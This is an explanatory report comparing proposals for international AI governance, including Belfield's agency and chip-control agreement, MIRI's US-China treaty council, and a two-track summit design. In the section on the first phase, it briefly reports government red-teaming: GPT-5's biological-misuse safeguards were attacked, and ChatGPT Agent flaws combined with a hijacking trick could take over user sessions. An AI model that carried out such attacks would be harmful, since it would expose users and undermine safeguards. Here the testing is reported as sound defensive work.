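The plan relies on controlling access to chips. A company that broke its national rules could not collect enough of them for a frontier training run, and a country that ignored the agency could not import them in large numbers. Belfield thinks this would work because few companies make the chips. Goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. The agreement would cover about one in 400,000 chips.

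The plan also depends on huge training runs remaining necessary. Belfield accepts that the case for the plan would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, let developers reach the frontier without such runs.

### National rules come first

A developer planning a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations would have to notify its government, describe its security, report its large data centers and share its safety tests. As these duties tightened over time, developers would need approval before training, auditors would visit data centers, and a regulator would decide whether a company could release a model.

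The threshold is a hundred times the one Trager and colleagues used as an example, and Belfield wants it to rise so that it always covers only a few systems. Christoph, by contrast, wanted IAIGO to be able to lower its limits. A rising threshold keeps the regulator's work manageable but worsens the problem Ho and colleagues raised about falling training costs.

The American part of this foundation has weakened since Belfield wrote. He built on a 2023 executive order that required developers to report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A new order in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days with a model before release and disclaims any licensing, according to Tanner and colleagues. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 while officials worked out how to test new models, according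 to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). That resembles Belfield's final stage, but the limit was requested rather than required, so an agency meant to harmonize national rules would have little American regulation to harmonize.

### What the agency would do

Belfield gives the agency the IAEA's dual mandate of spreading a technology's benefits while guarding against its dangers. The agency would have three tasks.

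The agency would first write standards on which levels of risk call for action, how to test models, how securely to protect their weights, and what to include in a safety case, a structured argument that a training run is acceptably safe.

The agency would then monitor companies and data centers directly, whereas Trager and colleagues' organization would examine national regulators. Belfield sees this as a difference of degree. Monitoring would begin with simple checks, such as whether a company's security matched its published policy or whether it notified its government before releasing a model. Later, the agency could use cryptographic methods to verify remotely how chips were being used without seeing the content of the work.

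On-site inspections would come last and cover only the largest clusters. Inspectors might only examine randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering with their monitoring features. This is a good answer to the fear that inspectors will take secrets home, because examining chips reveals little about algorithms. But the inspections would work only if the chips already contained those features. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, as AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out, but an ordinary chip carries no comparable trace of what it has computed.

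The third task, sharing access and benefits, gets the least detail. It could include training people, helping countries build computing infrastructure and choosing joint projects for the public good. Belfield names no budget or funder, and no state would have a right to a particular share.

Belfield's plan gives the agency no assembly, board or voting rule. It describes only the institutions the agency might grow out of: the national AI safety institutes, which would develop technical standards together, and the international AI summits, which would have a permanent secretariat and settle matters of policy. The summits already had a large track that included China and a smaller one for US allies. These two tracks could become an assembly and a board, but Belfield does not suggest this.

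The omission matters most when the agency judges whether a state has complied, because a negative finding would cut that state off from the newest chips. Belfield does not say who would make the finding or whether the state could appeal. Trager and colleagues also leave both questions open in their plan for certificates.

### How far the five phases have progressed

Belfield set out five phases leading to the agency. He expected the first to occur during 2025 and the next two to develop alongside it, through meetings already scheduled. He gave no dates for the last two.

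**1. National institutes test the next generation of models.** This has largely happened. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes months of work with the British institute, which attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and another product and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

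By May 2026, CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and OpenAI had given the US government early access to GPT-5.5 for national security testing (Rozen, 2026, *OpenAI provided GPT-5.5 to US for national security testing, executive said*). The tests have been useful, but OpenAI calls its arrangements voluntary, so those arrangements are weak evidence that companies would accept an inspector they could not refuse.

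**2. The institutes build a network.** This is partly done. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in November 2024, with Kenya among its members but not China. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became a network for measurement, evaluation and science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its first guidance document, which AISI described in July 2026, advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's abilities. Belfield wrote that a best practice becomes a standard once the institutes agree on it and build it into national regulation. The institutes have begun to agree on practices, but their guidance is not binding.

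**3. The summits turn shared views into safeguards.** This part of the plan has gone worst. At Seoul in 2024, governments said they hoped to have proposals for severe-risk thresholds ready before the February 2025 Paris summit. Tanner and colleagues list no such thresholds among the results of the summits held in mid-2026. None of the nine declarations G7 leaders adopted in June 2026 mentioned the Hiroshima process, the group's own reporting framework for AI.

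**4. Monitoring begins.** No agency exists to do this, and the tools are unfinished. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technology is not ready to deploy. He thinks a treaty pausing AI training today would probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites.

Belfield proposes that inspectors visit data centers, but calls this a long-term goal, noting that the IAEA took more than a decade to agree on its model for inspections.

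Scientists and engineers have therefore followed his path fairly closely, while governments have fallen behind. The next steps require governments, because nobody is obliged to accept the results of a test, however good it is.

### Chips as reward and penalty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars its parties from exporting nuclear material to states that lack IAEA safeguards. The Secure Chips Agreement would apply the same rule to large quantities of advanced AI chips. Chips become outdated within a few years, so a country could not escape the export ban by stockpiling them. If it later complied, the participating states could reconsider the ban.

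Participating states would first give each chip an identity and record its owners in a registry, which could begin with reports from just six companies. They would then make every holder responsible for passing chips on properly, with random audits. Later chips would contain controls of their own:

- **Location checks:** a chip answers a coded signal, and a delay of a few microseconds can show that it is farther away than its owner claims.
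- **Networking limits:** users cannot join enough chips together for frontier training.
- **Remote enforcement:** a chip slows down or stops unless an outside party keeps renewing its permission.
- **Shared control:** a large training run cannot start until several parties approve it.

Only in the last phase would the agreement make chip sales conditional on the agency's standards.

Parts of the tracking have begun. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Nvidia said it would require AI cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software verifies each chip's identity and location for audits by the US Commerce Department (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). The department also has new rules on remote access, which matter because customers who cannot import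 chips may be able to rent them abroad. Both measures serve US export controls. If the United States later shared the data with an AI agency, other states would have to trust that it had shared all of it.

A club of suppliers has also formed under Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026, including the Netherlands and the EU, and is planning a pilot scheme with Panama's ports to document shipments. Tanner and colleagues mention no requirement that members regulate frontier AI, so the club has some of the mechanisms of Belfield's agreement but not its purpose. Chips for Peace, a similar plan from LawAI, also relies on the allied lead in chips but begins with a promise by each member to regulate its own frontier AI.

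### A partnership run from Washington

The last institution would build frontier AI. Belfield expects a single cluster and training run to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2030, which would strain even the largest companies. The United States could share the cost with Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European countries, along with companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI. His model is the F-35 fighter program, in which allies contributed money and parts and received different levels of access. He admits that the program is notorious for delays and overspending.

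Belfield considers letting this body's members decide by consensus, by one vote each as in the IAEA's General Conference, or by votes weighted partly by financial contribution as at the World Bank. He expects the United States to reject all three because it might be outvoted or face deadlock. Allies could object or leave but would have no formal vote.

That gives real influence only to allies with something to withhold. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes essential chip-making machines, and Taiwan has the chip manufacturer TSMC. Belfield imagines such countries starting a rival project if the United States excluded them, though he doubts that those relying on American protection could do so.

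He ranks the partnership against a private project and a purely national one on seven qualities. It comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resisting misuse, second for security and last for feasibility. The ranking rests on his own judgment, and every option is Western. He rules out a joint project with China as neither feasible nor desirable. The ranking is therefore better support for including allies in an American project than for having such a project at all.

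### What a state outside would receive

Belfield names the United Arab Emirates as a large chip importer that might resent the agreement. To keep buying chips, it would have to regulate frontier training, track its chips and accept the agency's monitoring. Its chips might also need continuing permission from abroad, and Belfield does not say who could withdraw that permission. In return, the country would get the newest chips and perhaps a share of any benefits the agency arranged.

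That reward could shrink if the plan succeeded. Once the partnership was working well, chip makers might sell their newest chips to it first, or even exclusively. The partnership would later pass its used chips to licensed organizations in its member states. Since Belfield also argues that old chips soon become uncompetitive at the frontier, a compliant state outside the partnership could lose most of the reward while still being bound by all its duties.

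States with no frontier developers would give up less, because they have few training runs to restrain, and help with skills and computing could make membership worthwhile. But they would also have to accept rules they had no stated right to vote on. Belfield discusses sharing benefits beyond the partnership in a footnote, where he says that people who bear some of the risk have a fair claim to some of the benefit, and that poorer countries might bargain with their data or their help in preventing misuse. He leaves the terms of any deal to further research.

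The NPT committed the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament, but the leading states in Belfield's plan would make no comparable promise to stop or slow down. Countries that dislike the terms could instead join China's proposed AI organization, whose agreement 29 countries had signed by July 2026.

### Can the agency check the bloc that leads?

Belfield wants the agency to oversee the partnership, including the transfer of its models to licensed users. But both bodies would probably draw on the same group of allies, and the United States would run the project being inspected. The chip penalty would also be hard to use against Washington, because American companies design the leading chips. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea could in principle cut off what the United States needs, but Belfield doubts they could carry out this threat.

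He defends the plan by arguing that the other likely futures are worse. Export controls already keep advanced chips from China and have support from both American parties, so a scheme that let a country earn access would be milder than the present one. A bloc with a secure lead would be under less pressure to cut corners on safety. A project that included many governments and companies could not easily hide a training run or plan a surprise attack. The partnership could show China edited versions of its risk assessments and test results without giving away its advantage.

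The last point is the most convincing. A government that must explain its plans to a dozen partners is easier to watch than one acting alone. But this addresses only the fear of a sudden attack. China would also have reason to fear a permanent American lead, however openly the United States pursued it, and the plan is designed to preserve that lead. Belfield writes that a rival unable to win the race could submit, make a deal or threaten escalation, with measures ranging from sanctions to military strikes. His plan depends on China choosing a deal but offers it little in return.

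China may not even be able to get the chip controls loosened by proving that it complies with the standards. Belfield says the agreement would give China this option, but it would also withhold chips from states outside the agency, and he expects the agency to leave China out, partly because the allies fear espionage. China would have the option only if the agency admitted it or inspected it as a non-member.

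The plan would be more consistent if the partnership stayed closed and the agency admitted all states. The partnership holds the secrets, and the agency needs few of them because its inspectors mostly check chips for tampering. China and non-aligned states could then receive the inspectors' findings without seeing any model weights. They would still want a say in how the agency chose its inspectors and judged their reports, so the agency would need the governing organs that Belfield leaves out.

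He comes closest to proposing a deal between equals in a brief aside. He suggests that the rivals might need intensive mutual monitoring, like that in the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, because trust between them is so low. He calls this a possible fifth institution and leaves it outside the paper's scope.

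## A treaty run by a council of the United States and China

Belfield raised the idea of close mutual monitoring between rivals but set it aside. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, proposed a treaty based on it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on AI development that would apply to every member. A council of the United States and China would run them, so the design has a board of AI powers but no assembly.

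Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task. The authors argue that nobody knows how to control such a system and that developers may well build one before anyone learns how. They want to halt progress toward it until it is safe to continue, which could take decades, while letting people keep using existing AI. They cite a survey in which 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. They accept that governments were not ready to sign such an agreement in 2025, and offer the text for leaders to use if that changes.

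The treaty defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict before training whether a system will be able to do that, so the treaty limits computation, chips and research. Unauthorized training above these limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, and members may use force against such attempts.

### Limits on training, chips and research

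An expert staff called the Coalition Technical Body would oversee the training rules:

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | The state reports the code and data in advance, American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and safety testing |
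| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

The general ban begins at the same level as Trager and colleagues' proposed licensing, which is a hundredth of the level at which Belfield would have developers notify their governments. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the ban's threshold.

Clusters outside monitored facilities would be limited to the capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic speed, those chips would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A data center with 100,000 of them could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours.

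Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each party would have to move all larger clusters into declared facilities and register their location, type, quantity and serial numbers. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving any chips, it would have to give 14 days' notice and get the Technical Body's approval. Private owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work.

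The 120-day deadline looks optimistic. In an appendix, the authors expect states to register clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day and those of more than 1,000 by the tenth, but to need two years to find the smallest. They also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Falling training costs, the problem Ho and colleagues raised, would soon weaken limits on computation alone. After five years of the threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues cite, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what had once taken 3⁵ = 243 times as many, or about 2.4 × 10²⁶. The treaty therefore restricts research into:

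- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- ways to spread training across unmonitored sites or evade the thresholds
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- faster or more efficient AI chip designs

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. The Technical Body would divide restricted research into controlled work, which states must monitor, and prohibited work, which nobody may conduct, fund, teach or publish. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organizations. The paper argues that this is feasible partly because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers.

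Their rules concentrate on training new models because, in August 2025, they doubted that existing ones could do much to advance AI research. They say that controlling how people run models would require more invasive measures than controlling training. Models have improved a great deal since August 2025, so a treaty signed now would probably need to control both.

### The Executive Council

The United States and China are the Executive Council's only initial members. The council sets policy, adopts the budget, approves challenge inspections, and appoints the Technical Body's Director-General, whom it can recall. All its active decisions require consensus, so either country can block them.

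The council may invite other parties to join its discussions and see relevant secrets, but they have no vote. It also sets the scale of contributions to the regular budget. Only council members owe these contributions, so the United States and China would finance the agreement, and either could reject a division of the costs that it disliked.

The council would have considerable power over other countries' industries. It would have to approve by consensus any sale of equipment for making AI chips, even between two members. A Dutch company would need permission from both Washington and Beijing to sell such equipment to a South Korean chip maker. The council could also cap the total number of AI chips produced each year.

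The council has no elected seats, unlike the IAEA's Board, which Scher and colleagues say it emulates. It can add a member only by amending the treaty, which again takes consensus. The treaty sets no criteria for new members and no maximum size for the council. Scher and colleagues expect that the council may include other states with significant power or leverage over AI, but they leave the choice to negotiation. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of the two founders.

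A third council member would gain a veto but not all the founders' privileges, because several articles name the United States and China instead of the council. Training runs need approval from US and Chinese inspectors, and the Technical Body must give both countries all the information it receives, unfiltered.

### The Coalition Technical Body

The Director-General would serve a four-year term, renewable once. The staff would track chips, check how operators used them, classify research and collect reports of violations. They could also order a pause in a training run that showed worrying results.

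Either council member alone can veto any of the Technical Body's decisions, but both must agree to recall the Director-General. A Director-General who angered only one of them would keep the job but might have every important decision overturned.

### What the other parties may do

The parties together form a "coalition", but they never meet as an assembly with votes. An ordinary party may:

- complain about another party, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days
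- request a challenge inspection, subject to the council's approval
- send a representative to the division that classifies research
- recommend amendments, which the council need not adopt
- attend a review conference every three years
- take action, including military action as a last resort, against anyone trying to build superintelligence
- leave after 12 months' notice, once it has surrendered or disabled its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment

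Ordinary parties take part in decisions most directly through the seat in the research division, though a single council member can veto the results. The review conference has no stated powers. Amendments take effect as soon as the council agrees on them, so the two founders could rewrite every other member's duties, and a member that objected could only leave. The treaty also has no article on how a state joins or when it takes effect.

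### Lowering a threshold

The Technical Body might find that models trained just under the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ operations have become dangerous, and want to lower the threshold to 5 × 10²³.

1. **Evidence.** The staff test models that developers have trained within the rules. Other parties may receive a summary of the results.
2. **Proposal.** The Director-General proposes the lower limit. Any party can send in evidence, but none can require a proposal.
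3. **First day.** If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can put the new limit into effect immediately. Every party must then prevent larger training runs.
4. **First 30 days.** The change lasts 30 days "unless the Council objects", according to a post by MIRI on countries outside the agreement. A veto by either member could therefore presumably end it early.
5. **After 30 days.** The lower limit lapses unless both the United States and China have approved it. If either refuses, the ban goes back to 10²⁴.

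The procedure for less urgent changes is unclear. Article III has the Director-General propose them, which suggests that both council members must approve. Article XIV lets the Technical Body make changes subject to a veto, which suggests that they don't need explicit approval. Neither article sets a deadline. No other state can block a change or prevent its rejection.

### Two earlier drafts that included everyone

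*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes the same ban at 10²⁴ operations, with regulation starting at 10²¹, but distributes power in almost the opposite way. All parties would meet at a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits. The treaty has no council and sets no voting rule for the conference. Its parties promise only to negotiate in good faith on establishing an agency that would check compliance and adjust the limits.

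Miotti's treaty would take effect 60 days after a second state ratified it, so two countries with no AI industry could bring it into force. A companion plan, *Taking control* (2023), calls the agency MAGIC, short for Multinational AGI Consortium. Under the plan, most of the major AI powers would sign within a year of Britain's 2023 AI summit, but that year passed without a treaty.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the MIRI researchers' text, had both an assembly and a board. It appeared on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

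| | Miotti's treaty | Earlier MIRI version | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assembly** | Yearly conference of all parties | Yearly conference of all parties, with one vote each | None, only a review conference every three years |
| **Council** | None | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected by the conference | The United States and China |
| **Approving a challenge inspection** | Left to later negotiation | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
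| **Keeping an emergency threshold after 30 days** | No emergency procedure | Majority of the council if consensus fails | Consensus of the council |
| **Amending the treaty** | Not specified | No party may object | Consensus of the council |
| **Paying for it** | Not specified | All parties, on a scale based on the UN's | Council members |

The later MIRI version drops the assembly, the elected seats and majority voting, but keeps the main training thresholds. Under the earlier version, the council could have sent inspectors to an American or Chinese site over that country's objection. But any party, including a small state, could also have held up changes to the treaty by rejecting an amendment.

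### Why only two

Scher and colleagues favor a small council partly because most frontier AI development happens in the United States and China, so no agreement can work without both. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but no other country did, the next closest country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They think the two powers could use that time to attract or pressure nearly all other countries into joining.

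They also want the rules to change quickly as AI changes, which is easier when fewer governments have to agree. They doubt that either power would trust an international agency to watch the other, so each would run its own verification program, using its intelligence services and the Technical Body's data.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the plan to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the one between the Western Allies and the Soviet Union. Members of such an alliance need not trust each other or settle their disputes, so long as they fear a common enemy more than each other. The comparison is a good explanation of how the treaty might begin, but it is less encouraging about how long the treaty would last. The alliance with the Soviet Union lasted about four years, against an enemy whose threat was obvious. The proposed halt may need to last for decades, and some governments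 may never believe in the danger.

Under the proposal, the United States and China would start with a joint declaration, then make confidential yearly disclosures and give advance notice of large training runs. They would then test ways of checking each other before agreeing to binding limits. Most other countries would join a system that the two had already designed, and Ho and colleagues feared that this problem would make clubs hard to expand.

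### Duties for all, power for two

As members, Brazil and Kenya would be bound by the same training ban, chip register and research limits as China, but could not vote on them. MIRI expects smaller countries to hesitate, since monitoring would cost them more relative to their economies. It responds that the founders would pay much of the early cost, richer members would help poorer ones, and members could use the coalition's computing clusters. Countries that stayed out would lose access to new AI chips and might face import bans on their AI services.

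The founders would also give up the most because, unlike the nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they would have to stop their own most advanced programs. That is a good reply to the complaint that the duties are unfair, but it does not justify denying all other states a vote, especially when states that refuse to join face such heavy penalties.

The plan depends heavily on states that supply chips but have no seat on the council, and MIRI names Taiwan and the Netherlands as key players. Taiwan's disputed status makes signing difficult, so Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the treaty's principles and admit inspectors, as it does for nuclear safeguards. An assembly that received inspectors' findings and could question the council would give such countries some influence without slowing urgent decisions. An earlier version of the plan could have provided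 such an assembly.

### When the two disagree

Giving each founder a veto protects it from being outvoted, but the effects of a deadlock vary a great deal from one decision to another:

| What one founder wants and the other refuses | Result |
|---|---|
| Start a training run that needs approval | The run does not start |
| Loosen an article of the treaty | The article stays as it is |
| Allow a sale of chipmaking equipment | The sale does not go ahead |
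| Keep an emergency threshold after 30 days | The old, higher limit returns |
| Inspect a suspected site | No inspection takes place |
| Declare that a party has broken the rules | The council makes no finding |
| Uphold the Technical Body's order to pause a run | The order fails |

Deadlock slows AI development in the first three cases, as the authors would want, but weakens enforcement in the other four. The inspection rule is the most worrying, because a founder suspected of cheating could refuse to let inspectors in, which no state can do alone under the OPCW's rules.

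Scher and colleagues include other checks besides the council. Each founder would gather its own intelligence, have full access to the Technical Body's records, and be able to refuse to approve the other's medium-sized training runs. A refusal to allow an inspection would itself be a warning. These measures might detect a large secret project, but a small team working on better algorithms would be much harder to find.

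Article XII provides a more dangerous way around a deadlock by allowing any party with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence to sabotage or bomb the facilities, usually after trying sanctions and other peaceful measures. The other parties promise not to treat a proportionate attack as a provocation or retaliate for it. The council reviews the attack afterwards, but an attacker on the council could block a finding against itself.

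The paper argues that states would act in self-defense anyway, and that clear rules strengthen deterrence and make abuse less likely. This argument is more plausible for an attack on a small country's data center than for an attack on one in China or the United States. Between two nuclear powers, a threat to leave the agreement would probably be more believable than a threat to bomb a data center.

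### Keeping the leaders in place

Naming the two founders in the treaty avoids the kind of long argument the IAEA has had over which states are "most advanced". But it also gives them permanent seats, even if another country later matters more to AI. The halt would help preserve their lead, since nobody could overtake them by training a larger model or designing a better chip. The treaty would also give members no right to use models that others had trained.

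The council can add members, but neither founder has much reason to support this. Each new member would dilute the founders' influence and, because the council works by consensus, add another veto. Expansion would make the council fairer, but it would also deadlock more often. Majority voting would reduce deadlock, but the founders could then be outvoted.

The treaty requires governments to concentrate computing in monitored sites and keep watch on researchers, and they could also turn these powers against their own citizens. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but think the present course is worse, since it could leave one to ten people in control of the first superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral controls as safeguards. A council of two states that answers to no assembly would provide little transparency or multilateral control.

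The council would also have the main say over when the halt ends, so the two governments best placed to build superintelligence would largely decide when it was safe to try. The paper suggests waiting for several years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and for a globally monitored project to develop advanced AI, but the treaty's articles do not include these conditions.

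## A two-track AI summit with a restricted group for advanced AI

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the AI summits that governments have held since 2023 into two tracks, a restricted one on advanced AI and a wider one on AI in the public interest. This design is much lighter than Scher and colleagues' treaty, which would bind every member and leave the decisions to two of them, because it would bind no one. The memo's 30 authors include Trager and Belfield, whose own plans go much further, and Henry de Zoete, who led Britain's work on the first summit. Listed authors do not necessarily agree with every recommendation.

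### How the summits widened

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, had agreed on a declaration about frontier AI. A smaller group met on the second day to discuss safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists leaders from ten countries and the EU, along with ten AI companies, but does not list China. The Seoul summit of May 2024 kept the same format, and AI companies from several continents, including one from China, made voluntary safety commitments there.

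The next two hosts changed both the guest list and the agenda. France expected more than 90 countries in Paris in February 2025, and CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes a shift from safety to "action", meaning the adoption of AI. Delegates from over 100 countries came to New Delhi in February 2026. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* points out that the final declaration there did not mention frontier AI.

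In their memo, published a week before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues warned that the summit series could lose its focus, which is roughly what happened.

### The two tracks

Track 1 would cover "advanced AI", which the memo defines as systems that match or exceed the most powerful ones available. This definition includes specialized as well as general-purpose systems, unlike the usual definition of frontier AI.

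| | Track 1: advanced AI | Track 2: AI in the public interest |
|---|---|---|
| **Subjects** | Cross-border risks, regulatory convergence, geopolitics | Public benefits of advanced AI and its effects on society |
| **Who attends** | Countries that meet the entry criteria, and leading AI companies | Countries that the host invites or the steering committee proposes |
| **Who sets the agenda** | A steering committee of Track 1 members | The host |
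| **Meetings between summits** | One technical and ministerial meeting | Not specified |
| **Main result** | Agreements and political declarations | Discussion, perhaps with some joint projects |
| **Role in choosing hosts** | Members bid and vote | None |

Velasco and colleagues considered opening the summit to every country, but feared slow decisions and weak agreements. Track 2 therefore includes a wide range of countries but is not a universal assembly, because countries can attend only by invitation.

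The 16 suggested members of Track 1 are Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. This is the group from Bletchley's second day plus China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the Emirates. Adding China is the most important change, because the restricted group would then include both leading AI powers. No country from Africa or Latin America is on the list, although Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all attended Bletchley.

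The leading AI companies would also join Track 1. The argument for including them is that they know the technology, would have to carry out much of what the group agreed, and are few in number. Excluding them would affirm that governments are in charge, but the talks would lose technical depth.

The memo is less definite about the companies' status. In one place they might be full members, or observers if governments want to keep membership for themselves, while in another they are only observers. The steering committee consists of Track 1 members, so a company with full membership might help set the agenda for talks about its own regulation. The memo gives no test for which companies count as "leading".

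### Continuity without a treaty

States usually found an organization first, and its secretariat then arranges the meetings, as with the UN climate conferences. The AI summits began with the meetings. Velasco and colleagues want an organization to grow out of them gradually, using four devices in place of a charter:

- **Troika:** the previous, current and next hosts plan together, much as three successive EU presidencies share an 18-month agenda.
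- **Roadmap:** the steering committee keeps a plan covering several years and updates it with expert advice.
- **Core staff:** a small permanent team stays on from one summit to the next and works with people each host appoints.
- **Interim meeting:** Track 1 members meet between the annual summits to check progress on earlier commitments.

A fully independent secretariat would provide more continuity, but it would cost more and take longer to negotiate. The choice of host could also cause distrust. For example, the OECD provides a secretariat for one international AI partnership, but China is not an OECD member.

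Regions would take turns hosting, and Track 1 countries in that region would bid two years in advance. The suggested Track 1 membership includes no African or Latin American countries, so those regions could never host. Switzerland could not bid either, although the memo favors neutral venues and the next summit is in Geneva.

The arrangement's main weakness is that each host keeps final authority over what its summit produces. A government with little interest in frontier AI could accept the roadmap and still steer the summit toward something else. The paper acknowledges that sustained political will matters more than any design.

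Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), following up on *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, found that the summits still had an informal structure, host-driven agendas and an improvised secretariat, and again argued for two tracks. Parts of the troika have appeared anyway. The Emirates will co-chair the 2027 summit with Switzerland and host the 2028 summit, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit*. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) reports that Swiss officials told a workshop they were considering how to give the series a more permanent basis. But the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) announces a broad program on prosperity and trustworthy AI for 21 and 22 June, with no restricted track.

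### Four criteria and four countries

The memo suggests that admission to Track 1 could depend on:

- national AI capability
- jurisdiction over organizations that develop state-of-the-art AI
- a concentration of expert talent
- a regulatory framework, whether established or still developing

The list is open-ended. One table in the memo adds computing operations as a possible measure, followed by a question mark. The authors set no minimum for any criterion and do not say how many a country must meet. Here is how four countries might fare:

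| | United States | India | Switzerland | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI capability** | Yes | Depends on the threshold | Depends on the threshold | No, on most measures |
| **Jurisdiction over leading developers** | Yes | Probably not | Depends whether local offices count | No |
| **Concentration of experts** | Yes | Yes in total, less so per person | Yes per person, less so in total | Probably not |
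| **Regulatory framework** | Depends whether voluntary schemes count | Yes, if "developing" is enough | Yes, if "developing" is enough | Yes, if "developing" is enough |
| **On the suggested list?** | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The United States clearly qualifies on capability, since it has most of the world's AI computing power and most of the leading companies. But its federal scheme for frontier models is voluntary, so a rule requiring all four criteria might exclude the country whose participation matters most to Track 1.

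**India** is harder to judge. It used the Delhi summit to launch domestically developed models, and its government announced more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges. Chinese commentators cited by IAPS pointed to underdeveloped regulation, energy constraints and a shortage of top AI talent, though commentators in a rival country may be biased. India is probably on the list partly because of its size and potential, or because of the "geographical diversity" that the memo mentions elsewhere as a possible factor.

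Whether **Switzerland** qualifies depends on what "concentration" of talent means. The country has strong universities, and American AI companies run research offices in Zurich, but their headquarters are elsewhere. "Concentration" could mean the number of experts in a country, which favors India, or their share of its population, which favors Switzerland. Singapore's presence on the list suggests that a small country can qualify.

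Kenya has no frontier developer, but it belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, and participants in the Swiss workshop named its emerging regulation as one of several models worth studying. If meeting a single criterion were enough, Kenya would have a good claim to membership. The suggested list implies a stricter test, but that test is hard to reconstruct because the list includes Spain and leaves out Ireland, which falls under the same EU AI law and also attended Bletchley.

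The criteria therefore identify the United States and China and leave most other cases to judgment. A strict capability test might produce a group of two, like MIRI's council, while a loose one would readmit many of the countries from Bletchley. The memo proposes periodic reviews of the criteria and suggests that the core group might decide on new members. That would resemble the IAEA Board's power to designate its successors, and it raises the same problem of who chooses the first members. A host would probably have to send the first invitations and defend them.

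None of the criteria concerns a country's conduct, so a government could keep its seat even if its companies ignored everything they had promised at earlier summits.

### What voluntary commitments have achieved

The Seoul commitments are the best available test of what Track 1 could do. Companies promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, define thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They were to present their safety frameworks by the Paris summit. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), a civil society tracker found that six companies had fully met the commitments by the deadline, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

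That is a respectable result for promises that carry no penalty, but a poor one for a safety regime, because a single careless developer could cause the harm the regime is meant to prevent. IAPS found that several companies still had not published a framework a year later. The new commitments companies made in Delhi were milder, mostly to share anonymized data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages.

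A standing Track 1 could help with follow-up, because the same governments would meet the same companies each year and could ask about overdue commitments. Governments could also draw on those commitments when writing binding rules elsewhere, but only where they already want to regulate. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has already built on summit commitments, according to Velasco and colleagues. Track 1 itself could not inspect a data center, compel a company to hand over test results or stop a training run.

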